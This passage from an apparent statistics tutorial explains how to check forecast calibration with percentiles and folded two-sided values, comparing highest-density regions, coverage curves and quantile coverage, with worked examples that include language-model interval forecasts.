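The alternative is to measure extremeness by density. A *highest-density region* at level λ contains all the values whose density is above a threshold, chosen so that the region has probability λ. No other set with that probability is smaller. The density-based counterpart of v is the level of the smallest such region that contains the outcome. If the forecast is right and its density has no flat stretches, this level is also uniform, so an assessor could use either it or v.

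A lognormal forecast of a commodity price with a median of 100 dollars and a log standard deviation of 0.5 has its peak density at 78 dollars, below the median.

| Price (dollars) | u | v | Level of smallest highest-density region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 78 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 210 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The two measures disagree about whether 40 or 210 dollars is the more extreme price. The central 90% interval runs from 44 to 228 dollars, so it includes 210 but not 40. The 90% highest-density region runs from 31 to 195 and does the opposite. The central interval therefore covers more of the high prices that worry a buyer, but fewer of the low prices that worry a producer. Valentin prefers central intervals for skewed forecasts partly because they are "more conservative", which is true of the long upper tail but not the short lower one.

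Density has its own drawback, because it depends on the scale. The logarithm of the price has a normal distribution, whose highest-density regions are its central intervals. So the density-based level for a price of 40 dollars is 0.93 on the log scale instead of 0.76, though the forecast and the outcome are the same. The two-sided value is 0.93 on both scales.

The disagreement is larger when the density peaks at an edge. If the exponential forecast of a wait for a bus has a mean of ten minutes and the bus comes after six seconds, then u = 0.01 and v = 0.98, because the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to a wait that short. But the density is highest at zero, so no other six-second window was more likely, and the density-based level is 0.01. Both numbers are correct, because the wait was shorter than 99% of the forecast distribution and also fell where that distribution was most concentrated.

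When a forecast has two peaks, v can look absurd. Suppose a company is awaiting a court ruling. An analyst gives it equal chances of winning and losing, and expects its share price to be around 80 if it loses and around 120 if it wins, with a standard deviation of 5 either way. The median is 100. If the price ends up at exactly 100, v is 0, the most central value possible, although the analyst gave only about a 0.13% chance to a price between 95 and 105. The density-based level is above 0.999. A price of 80 has v = 0.5, although it is at a peak. The central 90% interval runs from 74 to 126 and includes the unlikely prices in the middle, while the 90% highest-density region has two pieces, from 72 to 88 and from 112 to 128. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, allow for such split regions when they summarise forecasts with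 several peaks.

### Other two-sided p-values

Statisticians have argued about the same choice since the 1930s, because a two-sided test has an obvious definition only when the distribution is symmetric. Two of the three definitions Kulinskaya compares are the *doubled* p-value, which is 1 − v, and the *minimum-likelihood* p-value, which is the probability of a value whose density is no higher than that of the observed value. The minimum-likelihood p-value equals one minus the density-based level.

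Her main example tests whether normal data have a stated variance, using six observations. The test statistic has a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is skewed to the right. If the sample variance is a tenth of the stated one, the statistic is 0.5, and the probability of a value that low is 0.0079. Doubling this gives a p-value of 0.016. The minimum-likelihood method instead adds the probability of a value above 9.26, where the density is the same as at 0.5. That probability is 0.099, so the p-value is 0.107 and a test at the 5% level would not reject the stated variance. For some true variances below the stated one, the minimum-likelihood test rejects only 1% of the time, compared with 5% when the stated variance is correct. With the doubled p-value, the rejection rate never falls below 4.5%.

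This is a strong argument against using density in a test that should detect variances that are too small as well as too large. The argument is weaker for a single forecast, where the question may be whether the outcome fell in a region the forecaster considered likely.

Kulinskaya proposes a *conditional* p-value, which compares the outcome only with other values on the same side of a chosen centre A. For an outcome y below A, it is F(y)/F(A), and for one above A, it is (1 − F(y))/(1 − F(A)). If A is the median, both denominators are ½ and the result is the doubled p-value. If A is the mean of the commodity forecast (113 dollars, at percentile 0.60), a price of 180 dollars has a conditional p-value of 0.12/0.40 = 0.30, compared with 0.24 from doubling. Kulinskaya recommends the mean for some common tests. For forecasts, the median has the advantage that it stays the median after a change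 of scale, whereas the mean of the log price is not the log of the mean price.

For routine checks of forecasts of one quantity, v is a sensible default because it can be computed from the percentile alone and does not depend on the scale. The density-based level is a useful addition when the forecast has well-separated peaks.

### In several dimensions, the fold is already there

A forecast of a position on a map has no median in the ordinary sense, because points in a plane have no natural order. For a multivariate normal forecast with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the usual substitute is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

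D² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ),

which measures the distance from the centre in standard deviations and allows for correlation. If the forecast is right, D² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of dimensions. The percentile of D² on that distribution is again uniform.

The percentile of D² is 0 when the outcome is exactly at μ and approaches 1 as the outcome moves away in any direction. In one dimension, D² is the square of the standardised error z, and its percentile is P(|Z| ≤ |z|) = |2Φ(z) − 1|, which is v. So the percentile of D² is the counterpart of v, and folding it again is a mistake because it is already folded.

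Valentin makes this mistake by applying |2u − 1| to the percentile of D². The paper defines the forecast region at level λ as the ellipsoid where D² is at or below its λ-quantile, so the percentile of D² is already the level of the smallest ellipsoid containing the outcome. In two dimensions, this percentile is 1 − e^(−D²/2). A perfect hit at the centre has percentile 0, which folds to 1, and a bad miss three standard deviations out has percentile 0.989, which folds to 0.98, so the two get nearly the same value. An outcome on the edge of the 50% ellipse folds to 0.

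The folded numbers are still uniform if the forecast is right, so a test for any departure from uniformity keeps its false-alarm rate. But a surplus near 1 no longer shows that the forecasts are too narrow. In two dimensions, about 19% of the twice-folded values are above 0.9 if the forecast standard deviations are twice what they should be, and about 49% if they are half, compared with 10% for a correct forecast. Valentin tracks a simulated robot with a two-dimensional normal forecast, finds a slight surplus near 1 in the folded histogram, and attributes it to occasional overconfidence. The histogram does not justify this conclusion, because positions too close to the centre would produce the same surplus. The paper also reports, without using the fold, that the 50% regions contained 46% of the positions. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, since the shortfall is small enough to be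 due to chance.

The simple remedy is to use the percentile of D² without folding it. An assessor can also project the forecast and the outcome onto a fixed direction, such as north–south. The projected outcome's percentile runs from one tail to the other, so folding it is correct.

### The same idea in other fields

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, use folding to check whether Markov chain Monte Carlo has converged. The usual diagnostic, R̂, divides the standard deviation of all the chains pooled by the typical standard deviation within a chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, but also when they have the same centre and different spreads, as when one chain is stuck near the middle. In a simulation with four chains, one of which had a third of the variance of the others, the older version of R̂ did not detect the problem. Vehtari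 and colleagues therefore fold the draws, replacing each with its absolute distance from the median, which turns a difference in spread into a difference in location. They then calculate R̂ again, report the larger result, and recommend using the draws only if it is below 1.01.

They measure each draw's distance from the median in the outcome's original units, then convert the distances to ranks. This puts the draws in the same order as v if the distribution is symmetric, but not for the skewed commodity forecast. There, 210 dollars is farther from the median of 100 than 40 dollars is, but has a smaller v.

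*Simulation-based calibration checking* tests the software that fits Bayesian models. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior distribution, uses it to simulate data, fits the model to the data, and finds the rank of the original value among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, the ranks are uniform if the software works. The R package SBC in effect folds these ranks when its function *empirical_coverage* uses them to calculate how often central intervals contain the true value.

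In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022), Modrák, Moon and colleagues tried a different fold, taking the absolute value of the parameter before ranking it. Valentin cites this as a precedent for folding percentiles. One test used a faulty posterior that gave too many low ranks for some datasets and too many high ranks for others, so that the parameter's ranks were uniform overall. The ranks of its absolute value quickly revealed the fault. Folding the original ranks could not have revealed it, because v is uniform whenever u is. Modrák and colleagues doubt that their fold has much practical use, since they had to construct the faulty posterior carefully and could not find a plausible bug that such a transformation detected best.

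In *conformal prediction*, v can also help to correct intervals. Conformal methods use past errors to set the width of new prediction intervals. Wang and colleagues measure error with |2F(y) − 1|, which they call the "PIT-centrality score", and calculate it for N past cases not used to build the forecasts. For an interval with coverage 1 − α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest, take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the central interval whose level equals that score.

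With the ten outcomes above and a target of 80%, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth smallest v is 0.94, so the method uses this forecaster's central 94% interval to get 80% coverage. For the temperature forecast, this widens the interval from 14.2–21.8 °C to 12.4–23.6 °C. If the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the method guarantees at least 80% coverage on average, but not for each kind of day separately. With a target of 95%, the position would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the method returns an interval that covers every possible value.

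## What do different forecasting errors look like over many outcomes?

When a forecaster's distributions are all correct, the histograms of the percentiles u and the two-sided values v are flat, apart from chance variation. If the forecaster keeps making the same mistake, the histograms take on a recognisable shape.

### The basic shapes

Suppose a forecaster always issues a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Any normal forecast reduces to this one if we subtract the forecast mean from the outcome and divide the result by the forecast standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of outcomes in each fifth of the scale when this forecast is right and when it is wrong in three ways.

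| Forecast | Value | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | u | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| | v | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Too narrow (true sd 1.5) | u | 28.7 | 14.6 | 13.4 | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| | v | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 39.3 |
| Too wide (true sd 0.67) | u | 10.3 | 24.9 | 29.6 | 24.9 | 10.3 |
| | v | 29.6 | 27.2 | 22.5 | 15.2 | 5.5 |
| Too low (true mean 1) | u | 3.3 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 20.9 | 56.3 |
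| | v | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 |

If the forecasts are too narrow, outcomes land in both tails too often, so the histogram of u is U-shaped and the histogram of v rises towards 1. If the forecasts are too wide, outcomes land near the median too often, so the histogram of u has a hump in the middle and the histogram of v is highest near 0 and falls towards 1. If the forecasts are too low, most outcomes land above the median and the histogram of u slopes upward to the right, a shape Bosse and colleagues call triangular. Forecasts that are too high produce the mirror image, with too many low percentiles.

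Milder errors are also visible if there are enough outcomes. The `scores` tutorial *Rank Histogram* simulates 100,000 outcomes with ten-member ensembles, so a correct forecast puts about 9.1% of outcomes at each of the eleven ranks. When the forecasts were too high by 0.3 standard deviations, 14.1% of outcomes had the lowest rank and 5.5% the highest. When the forecast standard deviation was too small by a factor of 1.3, the lowest and highest ranks each had about 14%. The surplus at the lowest rank is about the same in both cases, but the share at the highest rank distinguishes the two errors.

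### Too narrow or off centre?

In the table, the share of v values in each fifth differs by less than 1.5 percentage points between the too-narrow and too-low forecasts, although their u values are distributed very differently.

Interval coverage is no better at distinguishing the two errors. The forecaster's central 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645, and the central 50% interval from −0.674 to 0.674. The share of outcomes inside an interval from −z to z is 2Φ(z/1.5) − 1 if the true standard deviation is 1.5, and Φ(z − 1) − Φ(−z − 1) if the true mean is 1.

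| | True sd 1.5 | True mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the central 90% interval | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Inside the central 50% interval | 34.7% | 32.5% |
| Average v | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Above the median | 50% | 84% |

An assessor who saw only the first three rows would conclude in both cases that the intervals are much too narrow. The last row distinguishes the two errors, and calculating it only requires counting the outcomes above the forecast median.

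The difference matters because the errors need different remedies. Valentin recommends inflating the predicted variances when forecasts fail a test for overconfidence. If the true mean is 1, widening the 90% interval by 39% raises its coverage to 90%, but almost all the remaining misses are above the interval. Adding 1 to every forecast achieves the same coverage without widening the interval, and splits the misses evenly between the two sides.

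### What folding keeps and what it deletes

The near-match between the two v histograms follows from a general rule. Since v ≤ λ exactly when u lies between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2, the cumulative distribution function H of u over many outcomes gives

P(v ≤ λ) = H((1 + λ)/2) − H((1 − λ)/2).

Differentiating with respect to λ gives the density of v in terms of h, the density of u:

density of v at λ = ½ [h((1 + λ)/2) + h((1 − λ)/2)].

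The density of v is therefore the average of the density of u at two points that mirror each other around 0.5. For example, v = 0.9 corresponds to u = 0.05 and u = 0.95. For the forecast that is too low, the density of u is 0.12 at the first point and 3.14 at the second, so the average is 1.63. For the forecast that is too narrow, the density is 1.41 at both points. At v = 0.5, the averages for the two forecasts are even closer, at 0.75 and 0.76.

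Any density h can be split into a part that is symmetric around 0.5 and an antisymmetric part, which has the same size but opposite sign at mirrored points. Folding averages h at mirrored points, which keeps the symmetric part and cancels the antisymmetric part. A U or a hump is symmetric, so folding preserves it. Folding a slope keeps only its symmetric component, if it has one.

Some serious errors have no symmetric component. Suppose every outcome lies above its forecast median, with u uniform between 0.5 and 1. The density of u is 2 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half, so the densities at u and 1 − u always average 1, and v is uniform. Every central interval therefore has exactly the right coverage, even though every forecast median is too low.

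In a less extreme case that can easily arise in practice, a forecaster correctly describes what a single bidder will offer for a painting, but the assessor compares this forecast with the higher of two independent offers. Both offers are at or below the p-quantile with probability p², so u has density 2p, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. The average of the densities at p and 1 − p is again 1, so v is uniform. Yet 75% of outcomes are above the median. Outcomes fall outside the central 90% interval 10% of the time, as they should, but they exceed its upper end 9.75% of the time and fall below its lower end only 0.25% of the time. A buyer who budgets for the upper end will therefore run short almost twice as often as the 5% the forecast implies.

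If single offers are normally distributed, the higher of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the forecast mean, and its standard deviation is only 0.83 times the forecast's. The bias raises v, the forecast's excess width lowers it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

### Does a test on v detect bias?

Valentin proposes basing tests of forecasts in safety-critical systems on v, and makes two statements about bias that this rule gives reason to doubt. The tests are versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of values at or below λ and λ itself. For v, this is the largest gap between the coverage of a central interval and its level. The two-sided version counts gaps in either direction. The one-sided version counts only shortfalls in coverage, because a safety engineer can accept intervals that are too wide. With 365 forecasts and a false-alarm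 rate of 5%, the one-sided test rejects if coverage at any level falls short by more than 6.4 percentage points.

Valentin writes that bias pushes v towards 0 and that the one-sided test is "effectively blind to bias". One can check this for a normal forecast by shifting the true mean by δ standard deviations. The shift moves some outcomes out of the interval at one end and brings others in at the opposite end. For a small shift these nearly cancel, and an expansion of Φ(z − δ) − Φ(−z − δ) in powers of δ has no linear term. The coverage of the interval from −z to z falls by about

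δ² z φ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density. The loss is largest near z = 1, which corresponds to the central 68% interval. The percentile u responds much more strongly to the same shift, because the largest gap between its distribution and the uniform one is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, or about 0.4δ.

| Shift δ | Largest loss of coverage (points) | Largest gap for u (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
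| 0.25 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 38.3 |

Valentin's statement gets the direction wrong for this case. A shift always lowers the coverage of a normal forecast whose width is right, so it pushes v towards 1. The claim that the one-sided test misses bias is roughly true for small biases. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation lowers coverage by only 1.5 points, far below the 6.4 needed for rejection, while the ordinary two-sided test on u, with a threshold of 7.1 points, would usually detect it. But the loss of coverage grows with the square of the shift, and with a shift of one standard deviation the one-sided test would reject almost every time. This is desirable in a safety test, since the 90% intervals then miss more than a quarter of the outcomes.

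Valentin's other statement, that the two-sided test on v "detects departures in any direction", is false if taken literally. In the auction example v is exactly uniform, so the test would reject that forecaster no more often than a perfect one, however many paintings were sold. The test does detect both forecasts that are too wide and forecasts that are too narrow, which may be all that Valentin meant.

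Valentin's own data also count against testing v instead of u. For a year of forecasts of daily high temperature, the two-sided test on u rejected uniformity with a p-value of 0.001. The one-sided test on v did not reject uniformity for the same forecasts, and Valentin reports that the two-sided test on v gave a similar result.

Valentin attributes the rejection to a small bias in the forecast mean, but a constant bias is an unlikely explanation. With 365 forecasts, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 10 points, which would require a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The forecast standard deviation averaged 3.2 °C, so the shift would be about 0.8 °C, but the average forecast was within 0.1 °C of the average temperature. Skewed errors would better explain both the gap and the close match between the averages, because their median can be well away from zero even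 when their mean is near zero. Moderate skewness also produces an almost purely antisymmetric error in u, which folding removes.

### Other ways to get a U shape

So far the forecaster has made the same error every time. In practice errors vary with the circumstances, and a mixture of them can look like a different error. Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a U-shaped histogram, which meteorologists usually took as a sign of too little spread, can also come from a bias that depends on the situation, called conditional bias.

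Suppose a forecaster's distributions have the right width but are one standard deviation too low in summer and one standard deviation too high in winter. Gneiting and colleagues describe a similar forecaster, whose bias is +1 or −1 at random. The summer histogram of u slopes upward, the winter histogram slopes downward, and their average is U-shaped. Over a whole year, the five equal bins of u contain 29.8%, 14.1%, 12.3%, 14.1% and 29.8% of the outcomes. These figures are close to the 28.7%, 14.6%, 13.4%, 14.6% and 28.7% for the forecast that was simply too narrow.

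Counting the outcomes above the median no longer helps, because the share is 50% in both cases. The histogram of v doesn't help either. It is the same as for a constant bias of one standard deviation, because folding removes the difference between a shift up and a shift down.

The assessor needs to split the outcomes by something the forecaster knew in advance, such as the season, the location or the forecast mean. In this example, 84% of summer outcomes and 16% of winter outcomes are above the median. The `scores` tutorial exposes opposite biases at different locations by giving one location ten times the weight of each other location. This turns an almost flat histogram into a sloping one.

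A forecaster with a changing bias is overconfident, since the distributions are too narrow for the errors that occur. Widening them would improve the coverage, but a forecaster who discovers the seasonal pattern can instead correct the summer and winter forecasts separately and keep the narrower distributions.

Heavy tails can also produce a surplus of outcomes at both ends of the histogram. Suppose the truth follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the forecaster issues a normal distribution with the correct median and quartiles. The central 50% interval then contains 50% of the outcomes, but the 90% interval contains only 84%. If the truth were instead normal and the forecast were too narrow, 84% coverage at the 90% level would mean only 44% coverage at the 50% level. The centre of the histogram therefore distinguishes the two cases. The far tails do too, because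 the 99% interval misses 6% of outcomes when the truth is the t distribution and less than 3% when it is the wider normal.

Widening the forecast is a poor remedy here because it makes the middle too wide. A forecast that matches the standard deviation of the t distribution instead of its quartiles already has this problem. Its central 50% interval contains 67% of outcomes and its 90% interval contains 93%, while its 99% interval still misses about 2%. A histogram of u with few bins would show a hump in the middle and hide the surplus of outcomes at the very ends.

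Hamill points out that errors in the observations can distort the histogram unless the assessor allows for them. If a correct forecast has a standard deviation of 1 and the thermometer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the recorded temperatures have a standard deviation of 1.12. Only 86% of them fall inside the forecast's 90% intervals, so the forecast looks overconfident. The assessor can correct for this by adding the measurement error to the predictive distribution before calculating u.

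In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues examined a ten-member ensemble's two-day forecasts of temperature and wind speed at 90 stations across the United States, using 19 years of data. Most of the rank histograms combined a U shape with a slope. They then compared the distribution of all the forecast values at each station with the distribution of all the observed values. The two distributions differed in centre or spread at some stations and in the weight of their tails at others, and at still others they appeared to be completely different.

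They also showed that a U can appear even if each ensemble member varies as much over the years as the real weather does. This happens when the members are too similar to one another on any given day. The usual reading of the U is then correct, because each day's forecast is too narrow, but an assessor who checked only the members' long-run variability would miss the problem.

Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, take a U-shaped histogram to indicate that the intervals are too narrow. Gneiting and colleagues write only that it "often" corresponds to distributions that are too narrow, though they say without qualification that a hump indicates distributions that are too wide. This distinction is reasonable because, if a normal forecast has the right width, any bias, whether constant or changing, moves outcomes away from the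 forecast median and towards the ends of the histogram. Bias can therefore make the forecast look too narrow, but not too wide.

### Reading u and v together

It is best to look at the histogram of u first. If it is roughly symmetric, folding loses little information, and v gives a simpler picture of the width because it combines the two tails. If it slopes, v mixes the effects of bias and width, which the assessor has to separate before drawing any conclusion about overconfidence.

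Summary numbers can reveal bias, but they can also mislead about width. The `scores` tutorial on the PIT checks for bias by comparing the mean of u with ½, and for errors in width by comparing the variance of u with 1/12, or 0.083. For the forecast whose true mean was 1, the mean of u is 0.76, which correctly indicates that the forecasts are too low. The variance is 0.056, because the percentiles cluster near 1. On the tutorial's chart, a variance this low indicates forecasts that are too wide, although their width is exactly right. The average v of 0.64 wrongly suggests instead that they are too narrow.

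Converting each percentile to a normal score, Φ⁻¹(u), separates these errors more cleanly. The score is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean at which a normal distribution reaches that percentile. Gneiting and colleagues mention this conversion as a step in testing whether percentiles are independent. If the forecasts are right, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the shape of the original distributions. The scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for the forecast that was too low, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for the one that was too narrow. If a percentile is exactly 0 or 1, as can happen with simulated forecasts, its score is infinite and the method fails.

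For the ten outcomes whose percentiles ranged from 0.03 to 0.98, the normal scores have a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 1.32. If we take these figures at face value, the forecasts were slightly too low and their standard deviations should have been about a third larger.

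## How does the two-sided check compare with interval coverage?

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals stated for them. If a forecaster issues 90% intervals, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside them. The coverage of central intervals at every level gives exactly the same information as the distribution of v. In practice the two checks differ because assessors usually report coverage at only one or a few levels.

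### The coverage curve is the distribution of v

For a forecast with a continuous, strictly increasing F, an outcome lies inside the central interval at level λ exactly when v ≤ λ, since both conditions mean that u is between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2. Now take n forecasts, each with its own distribution, and count the outcomes that meet each condition. The counts must agree, so

share of outcomes inside their level-λ central intervals = share of v values at or below λ.

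Plotted against λ, the left side is the *coverage curve* and the right side is the empirical distribution function of v. The two curves are identical for any set of outcomes, whether the forecasts are good or bad. If the forecasts are right, the curve follows the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

In the ten-outcome example, the v values in order are 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.56, 0.58, 0.82, 0.84, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The coverage at each level is the share of these values at or below that level.

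| Level of central interval | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside, out of 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Expected if the forecasts are right | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |

The average of v minus ½ is the average shortfall in coverage over all levels. Here it is 0.616 − 0.5, or about 12 percentage points. This holds because an outcome is inside every central interval from level v up to level 1, so it adds 1 − v to the area under the coverage curve (before dividing by n).

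The scoringutils package has a similar summary, coverage deviation, which Bosse and colleagues define as the average difference between observed and stated coverage. Its size depends on which levels the forecaster published. For the ten outcomes, coverage falls short by an average of 23 percentage points over the 50%, 80% and 90% levels, about twice the average over all levels. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel. Pion and Vazquez avoid this by averaging the absolute gap over all levels.

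The identity needs an adjustment when F has jumps. For the football team with a Poisson forecast with a mean of two goals, the central 50% interval runs from one goal to three and contains 72% of the probability. A perfect forecaster's 50% intervals would therefore contain the outcome in 72% of such matches. Randomising the percentile before folding it removes this excess coverage.

### What a single level leaves out

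An assessor who checked only the 95% intervals in the ten-outcome example would find nine outcomes inside and no reason for concern. But the 80% intervals from the same forecasts contain only five of the outcomes.

Coverage at a single level also records only whether the outcome fell inside the interval, not how far inside or outside. The 90% interval for the temperature forecast ran from 13.1 to 22.9 °C. Highs of 12.9 °C and 3 °C would both count as misses, although v is 0.91 for the first and 0.9999994 for the second. Highs of 18 °C and 22.8 °C would both count as hits, although v is 0 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

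Two forecasters can therefore have the same 90% coverage and very different faults. Suppose forecaster A's distributions are correct. Forecaster B issues normal distributions with the right median and the right 90% interval, but the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. The expected numbers out of 1,000 outcomes are as follows.

| Two-sided value v | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
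|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 500 | 646 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 300 | 203 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100 | 51 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 90 | 55 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 10 | 45 |

Both forecasters' 90% intervals contain 900 outcomes. But B's 50% intervals are too wide, and outcomes fall outside B's 99% intervals four and a half times as often as they should. B's average v of 0.42 would also be misleading, because it suggests that the forecasts are too wide and doesn't show that too many outcomes fall far out in the tails.

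The choice of level can reverse a comparison. *t0* (2026) reports how often outcomes fell below various quantiles forecast by several time-series foundation models, pretrained models that can forecast series they were not trained on. From those frequencies, we can calculate the following interval coverage for two of the models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, averaged over 12 forecasting tasks.

| Stated level | 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
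|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 43.9% | 74.4% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| TiRex | 50.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

TiRex's coverage is clearly closer to the stated level at 50% and 80%, while Chronos-2's is at 90% and 98%. TiRex produces no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, and its software substitutes those two when a user requests more extreme ones. A request for a 98% interval therefore returns the 80% interval.

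In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau in language models. They asked small models to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, and to give intervals at several confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained 63%, 59% and 64% of the true answers.

If the forecasts were normal but too narrow, as the first figure alone might suggest, the 99% intervals would have covered about 84% of outcomes. A coverage curve is a distribution function, so it cannot fall as the interval level rises. The drop from 63% to 59% means that on at least some questions the model's 95% interval did not contain its 90% interval, and the two therefore cannot both be central intervals of one distribution.

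Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model uses only a random slice of its full distribution each time, and that this slice contains a share β of the probability. Its intervals would then cover β times the stated level, so coverage could not exceed β. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level, roughly matching the observed values.

### Quantile coverage keeps the direction

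*Quantile coverage* is the share of outcomes at or below each stated quantile. For a continuous forecast, it is the empirical distribution function of u, just as interval coverage is the empirical distribution function of v. An interval's coverage is the quantile coverage at its upper end minus the quantile coverage at its lower end.

| Stated quantile | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
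| Outcomes at or below it, out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The central 90% interval contains 8 − 1 = 7 of the ten outcomes. The table also shows that one miss was below the interval and two were above, which v alone does not show.

When forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall below the low quantiles and too few below the high ones, while forecasts that are too low have too few outcomes below every quantile. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) uses this difference to diagnose a forecasting model whose 80% intervals contained only 49.3% of outcomes. The share of outcomes below each quantile was too high at every level below the median and too low at every level above it, so the main fault was that the forecasts were too narrow. Pooling several versions of the model's forecasts widened the intervals and raised coverage to 75.7%.

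Checking quantile coverage can also show that one fault is gone while another remains. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), 57% of outcomes fell below the central forecasts of some decision-tree models trained to minimise squared error. After the models were retrained to predict the median, the share dropped to 51%, but the 80% intervals still covered only 73–74% of outcomes.

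The *t0* paper reports both kinds of coverage because an interval can have the right coverage even when its ends are both too low or both too high. In the painting auction, an extreme case, the central intervals had exactly the right coverage at every level, although both ends of each were too low.

If a full distribution or a set of quantiles is available, it is better to report quantile coverage. Subtracting the coverage of one quantile from that of a higher one gives the coverage of the interval between them, but interval coverage alone doesn't determine the coverage of each quantile.

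### When only coverage is available

Many forecasters give only an interval. An expert might say with 90% confidence that a bridge will cost between 40 and 70 million dollars. An assessor can check whether the cost fell in that range, but can't calculate u or v without guessing the shape of the expert's distribution. If the range is a central interval, v is at most 0.9 when the cost falls inside it and more than 0.9 when it falls outside. But experts may not divide the remaining probability evenly. If this expert put 2% below the range and 8% above it, the range would not be a central interval, and more misses above such ranges than below them would not be a sign of bias.

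Asking for a median as well as a central 90% interval takes little extra effort. With both, the assessor can place each outcome in one of four ranges of u, with boundaries at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, which is enough to detect a consistent bias.

Conformal methods also often produce sets without a distribution. Valentin recommends checking coverage at each level for these, because there is no percentile to fold. But some conformal methods, including the one based on the PIT-centrality score in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, can produce nested intervals for all levels from the same past errors. The lowest level whose interval contains the outcome then replaces v, and that level's distribution function is the coverage curve.

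Coverage is enough to reveal a large error. *A level is not a rank* (2026), an audit of ten conformal software libraries, measured how often their 90% intervals contained the next value in each of 250 monthly series. One method's intervals contained it only 60.4% of the time.

An assessor who has only intervals can still tell near misses from far ones by measuring how far the outcome fell outside the interval, in the outcome's own units. Epstein and colleagues used such distances to correct their models' intervals. For each past question, they recorded how far the answer lay outside the interval, using a negative number if it was inside. They chose one of these distances by the usual conformal rule and moved both ends of every new interval outward by that same amount, however uncertain the question. This brought coverage close to the stated levels.

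Coverage within a subgroup can be misleading if the subgroup is defined by the outcome. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) constructs 90% intervals around point forecasts, and those for wind speed cover 91.7% of outcomes. Among cases where the storm intensified rapidly, coverage falls below 90% for every method the paper compares. Some shortfall there is inevitable, because selecting high outcomes also selects those that fall above their intervals. For example, if a perfect forecaster issues normal distributions, the 90% intervals contain only 68% of the outcomes more than one standard deviation above the mean. Grouping cases by the forecast risk of rapid intensification would avoid the problem.

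### A worked case: numerical forecasts by language models

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested 11 language models on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. It generated the questions from news articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% interval.

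No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. The shortfall was partly due to how the models interpreted the request. When the prompt did not specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%. In a separate test of three models at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, coverage was too low at every level, and the shortfall was larger at higher levels.

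Coverage was lower for large quantities. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Since the groups depend on the true answer, some of this decline could come from selection, as with the cyclones. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, because the questions span many orders of magnitude and a moderate change would leave most answers in the same group. The prompt also asked for a median, so grouping by the forecast median instead would show whether the decline remains without this selection.

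The models' ranking depended on the measure. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better interval score. This score adds the interval's width to a penalty for how far the outcome falls outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor interval score, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to intervals that were wide and still missed.

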